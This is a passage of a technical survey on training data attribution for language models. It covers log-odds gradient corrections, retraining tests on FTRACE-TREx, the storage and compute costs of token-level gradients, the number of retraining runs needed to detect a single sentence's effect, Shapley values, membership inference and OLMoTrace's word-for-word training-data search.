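A model can't learn that f7 returns v7 from a document that never mentions f7, so the function's name is as necessary as the value. Yet in their results with log-odds, no type of token other than the answer appeared in the top ten at more than 1.4 times its expected rate. The map marks the answer the model had to predict and mostly leaves out the function's name.

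A direct test would retrain the model on two copies of the training documents, one with the highlighted tokens deleted and the other with the same number of other tokens deleted. Yu and colleagues ran a retraining test, but they removed whole training examples.

### Retraining on real facts

For that test, they used FTRACE-TREx, Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing benchmark. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters and chose 50 facts it had learned from the benchmark. They then used each method to select 11,522 training examples to remove, the number in the answer key for those facts. For each method, they retrained the model eight times without the selected examples and compared the results with models retrained on the full data. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points.

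| Method | Published version | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

This removal test is the strongest evidence for the log-odds correction, because it examines what the model learned from and involves no look-alikes. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of the answer key, lowered accuracy by 15 points. Removing the whole answer key lowered it by only 9 points. Removing the selection made by the log-odds version of EK-FAC lowered accuracy far more, although it contained only 27% of the answer key. An earlier removal test by Park and colleagues showed the same pattern.

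The improvement in TRAK looks larger than it probably is. Park and colleagues reported a drop of 34% for the published version, while Yu and colleagues found a drop of 8 points. But Park and colleagues combined ten models instead of one, and they measured the drop from an accuracy of 100%. In the newer experiment, models retrained on the full data answered only 86% of the chosen facts correctly, so some of the earlier drop may have come from retraining itself. EK-FAC's improvement from 30 to 44 points is a more reliable measure of how much the correction helps.

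Accuracy also fell on facts outside the chosen 50. For the log-odds rankings, it fell by 8 to 15 points on other facts with the same relations and by at most 4 points on facts with different relations. The removed examples evidently included many from which the model learns what kind of answer a relation takes. Still, the drop on the chosen facts was about three times as large.

Once the method used log-odds, selecting the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. This small effect is unsurprising because each training example is a single sentence with one gap to fill. Ten tokens may be a large part of such an example, and there is little irrelevant text to dilute the average.

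Chang and colleagues, however, found evidence against using log-odds. In their search of Wikipedia sentences, a plain comparison of ordinary gradients had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.064, which is poor but far above TRAK's 0.001. They attribute TRAK's lower score largely to its use of log-odds gradients and to correcting them once per text instead of once per token.

The results may conflict because the model in CATT had nearly memorised its documents, whereas in Chang and colleagues' search the average probability of the tokens in a sentence never exceeded about 0.4. When the important tokens are not saturated, log-odds has less to restore, but it still raises the weight of every token that is easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the second half of a common name. The correction may therefore be most useful after fine-tuning with many passes over the same text, the only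 kind of training in which Yu and colleagues tested it.

The fine-tuning also damaged the model more than usual. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 49.5%, and the three fine-tuned models tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%.

### How concentrated the evidence is

Top-token selection can help only if a few tokens carry most of the evidence, and that varies with the text. In Function Bindings, recall was near its best for a range of small cut-offs and fell as Yu and colleagues included more tokens. In Rule Routings, the best cut-off was larger, which makes sense for a document that presents its rule partly through eight worked cases. Yu and colleagues could compare cut-offs because they had an answer key, but someone tracing an ordinary output has no obvious way to choose between ten tokens and a hundred without one.

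Repetition on real web pages can also distort attribution in a way that the cut-off may not fix. Chang and colleagues asked what had led their model to say that something called "Présent" was in English. One of TrackStar's top passages was a repeated notice that a page "is only available in" certain languages, with "English" in each list. They suspect that many weakly relevant statements add up when a method combines gradients over a whole passage. A repeated word could also fill the top ten places, so selecting tokens would not necessarily lower this passage's rank.

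For most real facts, the evidence is probably also spread over many documents. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a Wikipedia-trained model on 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training corpus. It answered about 660 correctly. The counterpart model, trained without the sentences that name both entities and many that name only one, still answered about 400 of those 660 correctly. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since the test is multiple choice, and the filter will have missed some sentences that use alternative names. But many of the facts seem not to have depended on any sentence that states them.

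Their influential sentences suggest where else the knowledge could come from. Between 4% and 9% of the top ten stated the same relation for a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about the capital of France. In CATT, only the documents about f7 can supply its value. High recall there shows that a method can find concentrated evidence when it exists, but not how often facts in a real corpus have such evidence.

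## The computing cost of smaller units

To find evidence spread over many documents, researchers have to search much of the training corpus, which may hold hundreds of billions of tokens. If they already have the query, they can stream the corpus through the model, score each piece of text and discard its gradient. To answer later queries without another pass over the corpus, they have to store the gradients. Streaming takes about the same amount of computation for documents, sentences and tokens, but the storage needed for gradients usually grows with the number of units.

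### Streaming the corpus for a known query

Computing a training text's gradient takes a forward pass, in which the model predicts each token, and a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on the parameters. A training step uses the same two passes, so Grosse and colleagues estimate that scanning a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023.

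Token scores require little extra computation. The two passes already produce the input activation $a_t$ and the output gradient $b_t$ at every position, and the token-wise score $b_t^{\top}Pa_t$ needs only these and $P$, the matrix computed from the query. Scoring each sentence as a separate example also takes roughly the same time, since the model still processes every token once.

The training gradients don't depend on the query, so one pass can serve many queries. This is called query batching, and the obstacle is memory, because each query needs its own $P$ for every weight matrix. In Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, a feed-forward matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million entries. Grosse and colleagues approximate $P$ by a sum of 32 outer products,

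$$P \approx \sum_{k=1}^{32} u_k v_k^{\top},$$

which for a matrix of this size takes 655,000 numbers, or about 1% as many. On their 52-billion-parameter model, the approximation barely changed the scores, and it let them hold hundreds of queries in memory.

It also saves computation, especially for tokens. To score whole documents, one can add up $b_ta_t^{\top}$ over the document once and compare the total with each query. Token scores need a separate calculation for every query at every token. With the full matrix, this takes one multiplication per weight, compared with about three for the forward and backward passes, so each extra query would add about a third to the cost. With the approximation, the score becomes

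$$b_t^{\top}Pa_t \approx \sum_{k=1}^{32} (b_t^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}a_t),$$

and each extra query adds only about 0.3% for a matrix of this size.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured in *dattri-LLM* how well libraries share work across queries when scoring whole sequences. On a model with 410 million parameters, their own library took 223 seconds to score 1,024 sequences against one query with EK-FAC, and 230 seconds against 16 queries. Bergson, another library, took 278 and 461 seconds. Methods that move the parameters towards the query and compare log-probabilities can't share a pass across queries, because each query needs its own altered copy of the model.

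Even a shared pass takes a long time. With a 7-billion-parameter model on four H200 graphics processors, Liu and colleagues' library scored 84 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, using a compressed version of EK-FAC. At that rate, 160 billion tokens would take about 43 days. This is probably an overestimate, because the timed run covered only 512 sequences and included the one-off work of estimating the curvature.

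### Storing gradients for later queries

Suppose researchers want to store a gradient for every unit in a corpus of 160 billion tokens. The figures in the table are for gradients of 65,536 numbers, at two bytes each, and a system that reads 10 gigabytes per second.

| Unit | Number of units | Storage | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of 512 tokens | 312 million | 41 terabytes | 68 minutes |
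| Sentence of 25 tokens | 6.4 billion | 840 terabytes | 23 hours |
| Single token | 160 billion | 21 petabytes | 24 days |

The text itself would fit in about 320 gigabytes. The vector size comes from TrackStar, for which Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. Their index took up 87 terabytes, or roughly four bytes per number.

Reading time matters because a search that compares the query with every unit has to load the whole store. *LoRIF* reports that an earlier method, LoGRA, spent 96% of its query time loading gradients.

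### Compressing each gradient

The vectors in the table are already heavily compressed. One uncompressed gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, according to *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026). The usual way to compress a gradient is random projection, which multiplies it by random matrices to produce a much smaller one while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. For TrackStar, Chang and colleagues pooled the model's layers into 16 blocks and reduced each block's gradient to a 64-by-64 matrix, for a total of 65,536 numbers.

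Projection adds random error, and the error grows as the vectors get smaller. Chang and colleagues found that larger vectors improved both fact retrieval and the one-step training test. For their 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving when the vectors reached 65,536 numbers, but they didn't have enough memory to try larger ones. They suspect that fact retrieval needs especially large vectors because a model has to distinguish so many people and places.

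Liu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by removing 50 training sequences one at a time and comparing the effects with each method's scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, projection cut EK-FAC's running time from 57 minutes to 2, but the rank correlation between its scores and the measured effects fell from 0.40 to 0.30. For GPT-2, the correlation was slightly higher with projection (0.70) than without it (0.66). A compression setting that works on a small model may therefore be too severe for a larger one.

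Another option is to use gradients from only some layers. Hinterleitner and colleagues searched for the parts of a model whose gradients best identified which of five candidates was the original of a paraphrased training example. Using less than 5% of the parameters gave 99.8% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the full gradient. When they replaced the paraphrased answer with one written by the model, accuracy was about 36% for the best selection and 22% for the full gradient, compared with 20% for guessing. Choosing the layers took about 4 hours of computation, while their random projections took over 900. The accuracy figures may overstate how well the method works, since the search maximised the same measure. Dropping layers can also change which kinds of text rank highly, as Grosse and colleagues found when they compared layers.

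### Storing tokens as pairs of vectors

A single token's gradient can be stored in fewer numbers than a document's, because for one weight matrix it is the outer product $b_ta_t^{\top}$. If projection reduces $b_t$ and $a_t$ to 64 numbers each, one can store those 128 numbers instead of the 4,096 in their outer product, without losing any more information. With 16 such matrices, the token store takes about 655 terabytes, compared with the 21 petabytes in the table, which is the size when each token takes as many numbers as a document.

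That is less than the 840 terabytes for sentences, and the sentence and document gradients can be computed from it, since each is a sum of token gradients. The calculation assumes that each small matrix comes from a single weight matrix, but TrackStar pools several layers into each one, so a token's gradient is no longer a single outer product.

For longer texts, the pairs take more space than their sum. With 64-by-64 matrices, the two take equal space at 32 tokens, so the pairs are smaller for an average sentence but 16 times larger for a sequence of 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues' library therefore stores the summed matrix for long sequences by default when it uses projection. The sum is enough to score the whole sequence, but not to recover the token scores.

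*LoRIF* compresses the sum further by approximating it with one or a few outer products. It needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA at similar quality, and it worked on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a single outer product, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. But the product for a whole sequence blends all its tokens, so these stores can't supply token scores either.

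### Searching only part of the corpus

Discarding texts that share few words with the query can reduce the computation a search needs. Grosse and colleagues sometimes computed influence only for the 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap, using a variant of BM25. They warn that this filter misses cases where the model learned from a text on a related theme with different wording. It also makes queries hard to compare, because different results may reflect the filter rather than the model. For most queries, they estimated they would need to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find as many highly influential ones as the filtered search did. They therefore scanned at least 10 million for most of their results.

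Filtering by words is riskier for sentences than for documents. A document about a woman's life will contain her name, but the sentence "She moved there in 1921" does not, so a sentence-level filter could discard it for a query about her.

If the developers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, researchers can store gradients for only the added parameters. Quirke and colleagues report that this makes each gradient orders of magnitude smaller. But these gradients relate to what the adapter learned, so researchers can't use them to find which pretraining text the original model learned a fact from.

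*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate the rankings that LoRA gradients give. The encoder processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute. Its scores are predictions of gradient scores, so they can add their own errors to those of the gradient method.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves time rather than storage. It organises the stored vectors and compares a query with only the most promising ones, so it may miss some high-scoring units. Bergson offers it through the FAISS search library, alongside exact search. Chang and colleagues used exact search for TrackStar.

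The way to get token scores with the least computation is to store one gradient per document, shortlist the highest-scoring documents for a query, and run the model again on only those. At 84 sequences per second, recomputing the gradients of the top thousand would take about 12 seconds. This works only if the shortlist includes the right documents, and it may not, because averaging can hide a sentence that matters. A longer shortlist helps, but nobody knows in advance how long it must be. Ranking documents by their highest-scoring tokens would avoid the problem, but that requires token scores for every document, which stored document gradients can't provide.

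### The scale that existing systems have reached

Searching compressed gradients for token-level influence dates back at least to RapidIn, which Lin and colleagues described in 2024 in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*. Hinterleitner and colleagues list RapidIn among the methods that project full gradients into a smaller space.

The same year, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search an entire 160-billion-token pretraining corpus for thousands of queries without filtering it first. Their index has one vector per passage, and passages average about 440 tokens, so the index is close to the size in the first row of the storage table.

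Bergson can store gradients for sequences or for single tokens. Quirke and colleagues timed gradient collection on 10 million tokens, for models with up to 12 billion parameters. Storing gradients for every token is more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Their biosecurity experiment used 130 million tokens. Storing the gradients for those tokens would take 17 terabytes at the vector size in the table, or about half a terabyte as pairs of vectors. They instead used MAGIC, which doesn't need stored gradients.

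MAGIC is accurate but slow. In Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it took 21 minutes to score 64 queries, while compressed EK-FAC took 15 seconds. MAGIC also ran out of memory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues timed Bergson and dattri-LLM on larger models too, and the table shows how many 512-token sequences each scored per second on four H200 processors.

| Parameters | Grad-Dot, dattri-LLM | Grad-Dot, Bergson | EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | EK-FAC, Bergson |
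|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 68.8 | 337 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 43.2 | 116 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 | 38.6 | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | out of memory |

The EK-FAC columns aren't directly comparable, because dattri-LLM used compressed gradients to estimate the curvature, while Bergson used full ones. All these speeds are for sequence scores.

Liu and colleagues show token scores only for a 410-million-parameter model, using Grad-Dot, K-FAC and EK-FAC. They caution that scores from other methods may not divide among tokens in the same way. In one example, the query was the word "shrimp" in a sentence saying that the plain maskray, a stingray, "feeds on caridean shrimp". The training passage says that its diet "consists predominantly of caridean shrimp". K-FAC and EK-FAC gave the highest scores to "of caridean", just before the word the model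 had to predict. Grad-Dot gave its highest scores to other positions, including the end of "hunts".

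## Whether the effect of one sentence can be measured

The most direct way to check a sentence's score would be to delete the sentence, retrain the model and see how the output changes. But even two training runs on the same data produce different models, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order. If the sentence's effect is smaller than these random differences, comparing one model trained with it to one trained without it reveals almost nothing about that effect.

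### How many training runs a test needs

Averaging over many runs reduces the chance differences. Suppose the query's log-probability has a standard deviation of $s$ across runs on the same data, and removing a unit changes its average by $d$. Researchers train $n$ models with the unit and $n$ without it. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the usual 5% significance level detects a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives

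$$d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

If removing a document shifts the log-probability by $s/2$, the test needs 64 runs per condition. The number needed for a single sentence depends on how the document's effect is distributed across its sentences. If its 20 sentences contribute equally, each shifts the log-probability by $s/40$, and testing one of them takes 25,600 runs per condition. If one sentence accounts for the whole effect, 64 runs per condition are enough to test it.

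In practice, researchers wouldn't know which sentence to test. Testing all 20 gives 20 chances of a false alarm, and the standard correction is to require a significance level of 0.25% for each test. That raises the requirement to about 120 runs per condition, or roughly 2,500 in total if every test uses the same full-data runs for comparison.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives an idea of the size of $s$. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs. Detecting a change of 0.001 in that loss would take about 1,100 runs per condition. The loss on a single output probably varies more, since it averages over far fewer tokens. Broad patterns vary less from run to run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that training generally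 followed a very similar course, apart from a few outlier runs.

### Sharing the starting parameters and data order

Researchers can reduce the noise by training models in pairs. Both models in a pair start from the same parameters and take the data in the same order, but only one trains on the unit in question. Some of the chance differences then cancel. If the results within a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is about

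$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-\rho)\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the 25,600 runs per condition become 2,560.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without a preliminary stage on synthetic data, using three random seeds. Average test scores without the stage were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains from adding it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gains varied less than the scores, although differences between independent runs would normally vary more. On the grammar benchmark BLiMP, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even its sign is uncertain. Removing one sentence from the training data is a far smaller change than adding a stage of training.

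Sharing only the starting parameters or only the data order between runs helps little. For the 300-million-parameter model, sharing only the starting parameters reduced the standard deviation from 0.0082 to 0.0072, and sharing only the data order reduced it to 0.0076.

Even sharing both may not be enough, because training can amplify tiny differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested this by fixing every source of randomness and then changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting models varied about as much as models trained with different random seeds, in both image classification and language modelling. Removing a sentence disturbs the weights at least as much, so the two runs in a pair can end up different for reasons unrelated to what the sentence says. Pairing should therefore work best when training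 is stable, as it often is when fine-tuning an existing model. Dai and colleagues paired their runs but removed 60,000 sentences at a time, which gave them a much larger effect to detect.

### Experiments that remove single examples

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for small image classifiers. They trained ten models with a given training image and ten without it, and took five snapshots from the end of each run. They then tested whether the training image had changed the loss on a test image by more than chance, and did this for every combination of 150 training images and 900 test images of handwritten digits.

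The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the image had no effect. On the digits, it averaged 0.331 with different starting parameters and 0.025 when the starting parameters were shared and only the data order varied. For 500 colour photographs of objects and animals, the averages were 0.692 and 0.487 respectively. Larger networks were noisier. With shared starting parameters, the average on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a fine-tuned transformer.

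If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5. Averages well above that suggest the test is not well calibrated, so comparisons between conditions are more informative than the p-values themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of images with a consistent effect were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

Each digit made up 1/150 of its training set, while each sentence in Dai and colleagues' corpus was one of 2.4 million. Most language models train on far more text.

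Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same problem. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and attribution as predicting how that distribution would change without a given example. They argue that influence functions should be expected to disagree with leave-one-out retraining when removing one example barely changes the distribution, even if the method is sound. In their small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution without the example well. However, when the change is tiny, a method that predicted no change would also come close. Nguyen and colleagues examined the changes themselves and found that no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of removal.

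A training example can also affect a model's predictions without changing their average much. In a simple regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, a sentence could make models learn a fact more reliably, and a test that compares only averages could miss this.

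### When other sentences say the same thing

More training runs don't help if the true effect is zero. If a fact appears in 50 places in the training data, removing one of them may change nothing, even though removing all 50 would keep the model from learning the fact.

A small example shows why the effects of individual sentences may not add up to their combined effect. The table gives the probability of the right answer after training with different combinations of two sentences. In the "copies" case, each sentence states the whole fact. In the "two steps" case, one sentence states that a poet came from Amsterdam and the other that people there speak Dutch, and the model needs both to name the poet's language.

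| Sentences in the training data | Copies | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the first | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Only the second | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing both sentences lowers the probability by 0.8 in either case. If the sentences are copies, removing one lowers it by 0.1, so the two individual effects add up to 0.2. If they are two steps, removing either one lowers it by 0.8, so the individual effects add up to 1.6.

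Influence functions have the same limitation, because the usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared these sums with the effects of actual retraining for models simpler than neural networks. The sums correlated strongly with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that a group of related examples often has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

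Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of examples. They approximate the query's loss $f$ with a curve instead of a straight line. If removing a group $S$ shifts the parameters by $\delta_S$, the loss changes by about

$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^{\top} H_f\,\delta_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second grows with the square of the shift and is typically positive for similar examples.

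For example, suppose removing one of two identical sentences gives a first term of 0.10 and a second term of 0.02. Removing both doubles the shift, which doubles the first term to 0.20 and quadruples the second to 0.08. The loss therefore rises by 0.28, while the rise predicted by summing influences is only 0.20. Adding two more copies reverses the sign of the first term only, so the loss falls by 0.12 instead of the predicted 0.20. Summing influences therefore understates the damage from removing copies and overstates the benefit of adding them.

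Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and small model, and found that it substantially improved the rank correlation with real retraining. They didn't test it against retraining for language models. The correction also starts from the behaviour of the finished model, so it may miss an abrupt change, such as when the last of 50 copies is removed.

### Dividing the credit

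The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group's total effect among its members. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data. Imagine adding the training units one at a time in a random order and retraining the model after each addition. A unit's Shapley value is the average change when it is added, taken over all possible orders. If $U(S)$ is the query's probability after training on the set $S$, and the full set $D$ has $N$ units, the value of unit $z$ is

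$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big].$$

For the two copies in the table, whichever sentence comes first raises the probability by 0.7, and the other raises it by 0.1. Each comes first half the time, so each has a value of 0.4, and the values add up to the group's effect of 0.8. In the two-step case, whichever sentence comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.8, so each also has a value of 0.4. The Shapley value divides the total fairly in both cases, but it doesn't show whether losing one sentence would matter.

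Bai and Zhi (2026) show in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* that if $m$ examples are interchangeable and any one of them is enough, each has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero and a Shapley value of $1/m$ of the total. This suggests a way around the detection problem. If 50 sentences really are interchangeable, researchers can measure the effect of removing all of them and give each one-fiftieth of the credit. Each sentence's share then comes from a fairness rule rather than from a measurement of that sentence's own effect.

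*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) recommends Shapley values for paying copyright owners, because two owners with nearly identical data would both get leave-one-out scores close to zero. But Shapley values divide credit equally between owners of identical data, which rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that a company could duplicate an entire dataset and claim half of its value, and proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for which data came first.

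### How widely influence is spread

Whether a sentence has a measurable effect depends partly on how many other texts contribute to the same output. For most of the queries that Grosse and colleagues studied in their 52-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest influence scores roughly followed a power law, so the number of sequences above a given score fell by about the same factor each time the score doubled. This gives a long tail of unusually influential texts. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the sequences they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

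However, 1% of a scan of 10 million sequences would still be 100,000 sequences. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the outputs came from the combined contributions of many sequences, because even the highest scores were small compared with the information in the whole completion. They caution that their percentages are crude, because counting only positive scores includes random fluctuations that negative scores would otherwise cancel. Influence may therefore be more concentrated than the percentages suggest.

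Few sequences scored above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10% in the completion's probability. Suppose the completion's log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across training runs, and a score of 0.1 equalled the true effect of removing the sequence. Detecting that effect would take 64 runs per condition. A sequence of 512 tokens contains about 20 sentences of average length. If each contributed equally to the effect, detecting one sentence's share would again take 25,600 runs per condition.

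### The trace a text leaves on the model

Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, gives separate evidence about how much effect a text has. It usually relies on a model's tendency to predict its training texts slightly better than comparable new ones. The effect of a training text should be easiest to see in the model's predictions of that text.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested this at four sizes of text in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). They used models whose training data came with a random set of held-out documents, so differences in topic or date couldn't reveal which texts were in the training data. They combined ten simple measures of how well the model predicted a text, then pooled the results over longer texts. The table gives the AUROC for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This is the probability that a random training text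 scores higher than a random held-out one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Unit | Scientific papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph (up to 2,048 tokens) | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Detection was essentially at chance for single sentences, though large collections were often detectable. Averaging weak signals across many passages reduces noise, as averaging across repeated training runs does. If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.528 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between training and held-out paragraphs. Averaging the scores of 100 independent paragraphs would increase the gap to one standard deviation and raise the AUROC to 0.76. Averaging achieves little when the signal in each part is close to zero.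 Puerto and colleagues found that pooling worked only when the AUROC for paragraphs was above about 0.51.

Puerto and colleagues' full results include two exceptions, with sentence scores of 0.865 for computer code and 0.931 for general web pages. Paragraphs from the same sources scored at chance, and they do not explain the difference. An error or a quirk of the sample seems more likely than a real trace.

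Sentences were detectable in a model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for sets of 20. But for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over additional Wikipedia text, the AUROC was 0.498 for sentences, about chance, and 0.997 for collections of 500 documents.

The attacks in these experiments were fairly weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger one that compares the model with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data. About half of the reference models were therefore trained on any given text, and comparing the two halves measures the text's average effect on its own loss. With one pass over the data and a standard amount of training, the AUROC ranged from 0.547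 to 0.699 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

For their 140-million-parameter model, it was 0.683. If every text had the same effect, each would shift the model's loss on that text by about 0.7 standard deviations. The texts averaged about 400 tokens, so dozens of runs may be enough to measure a whole web page's effect on the model's prediction of that page. The effect of one of its sentences on some other output is presumably much smaller.

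Hayes and colleagues found that even for whole texts, tests of whether a text was in a particular model's training data were unreliable. Many training texts had close to an even chance of being identified, and the result could change if the training data were in a different order. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to identify.

Membership inference can fail even when a sentence has affected the model. If the training data contain many similar sentences, the model may predict an unseen sentence as well as one it was trained on. *EL-MIA* (2025) provides a benchmark for detecting single sensitive entities, which are smaller units than sentences, because most earlier tests used sequences of a fixed length.

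### The effect within one fixed run

One reply to the problem of noise is that people often want to explain a particular model, not the average of all the models training could have produced. If the run is fixed and training responds smoothly, the derivative that MAGIC computes for a sentence has an exact value, so researchers don't have to average over runs.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about Shapley values. Values based on retraining measure a sentence's average contribution to the training procedure and are unstable because training is random. Wang and colleagues instead divide the credit at each step of the actual run and add up the results. In the simplest version, a text's value at a step is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient. This avoids retraining, but it can give identical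 sentences different values. If the model learns a fact from early copies of a sentence, later copies will have small gradients and get little credit.

Fixing the run makes the effect well defined, but the sentence may not have a similar effect in another run. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, MAGIC's scores for the same blocks of text were almost uncorrelated between runs.

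If researchers delete a sentence and repeat the training run with everything else fixed, the deletion caused any difference they find. But in an unstable run, deleting an unrelated sentence could have changed the output by as much. To separate what the sentence taught the model from the disturbance that any small change can cause, researchers would have to repeat the comparison across many runs.

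The derivative also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If 50 sentences state the same fact, giving one of them slightly less weight may barely change the output. The derivative for each sentence could therefore be close to zero even if the model learned the fact only from those 50 sentences.

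## Finding the same or similar text in the training data

Searching the training data for text that resembles the output avoids the problem of redundancy, because a search can find all 50 copies of a phrase, whether or not the output depended on any of them. It also requires no gradients or retraining, so it can cover a whole training set and still pick out single phrases. However, the results don't show which text led to the output.

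*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. The largest model it covers has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace highlights phrases in the model's answer that occur word for word in those documents, and lists the matching documents beside the answer.

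### Word-for-word matches

The first of OLMoTrace's five steps finds the longest matches. A match must begin and end with whole words, stay within a sentence or line, and not be part of a longer match. Scanning trillions of tokens for every possible phrase would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there.

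Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932 after a fire." Starting from "opened", the lookup finds where the rest of the sentence would belong in the list, perhaps between "opened in 1929 by the mayor" and "opened in 1932 to road traffic". One of these two neighbours always shares the longest beginning with the rest of the sentence, so the longest match from "opened" is "opened in 1932". Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list left to search. OLMoTrace does one lookup from each token of the answer, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For example, it discards "opened in 1932" if the training data also contain "The bridge opened in 1932".

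In the second step, OLMoTrace keeps the rarest matches. It multiplies together the frequencies of each match's tokens in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest products. The number of matches kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens. The table shows how this works for two invented phrases, treating each word as one token.

| Phrase | Token frequencies | Product | Documents containing it |
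|---|---|---|---|
| "one of the most popular" | 0.003, 0.03, 0.05, 0.001, 0.0001 | $4.5\times10^{-13}$ | 5 million |
| "Halvorsen swing bridge" | $10^{-7}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-16}$ | 4 |

If there is room for only one of them, OLMoTrace keeps the name of the bridge, although it is shorter. In the third step, it retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. A user would therefore see all four documents about the bridge, but only ten of the five million that contain the common phrase. Those ten would reveal almost nothing about where the model learned the phrase. When Liu and colleagues ranked matches by rarity instead of length, the share of answers whose first document was relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

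The fourth step merges overlapping matches into one highlight and merges snippets from the same document. The fifth ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query. Each document first appears as an 80-token snippet around the match, which the user can expand to 500 tokens.

The first three steps, run without graphics processors, took 4.5 seconds on average for 98 conversations. The index fits on 40 terabytes of disk, or about 9 bytes per training token. TrackStar's stored gradients took up about 540 bytes per token and could distinguish only whole passages.

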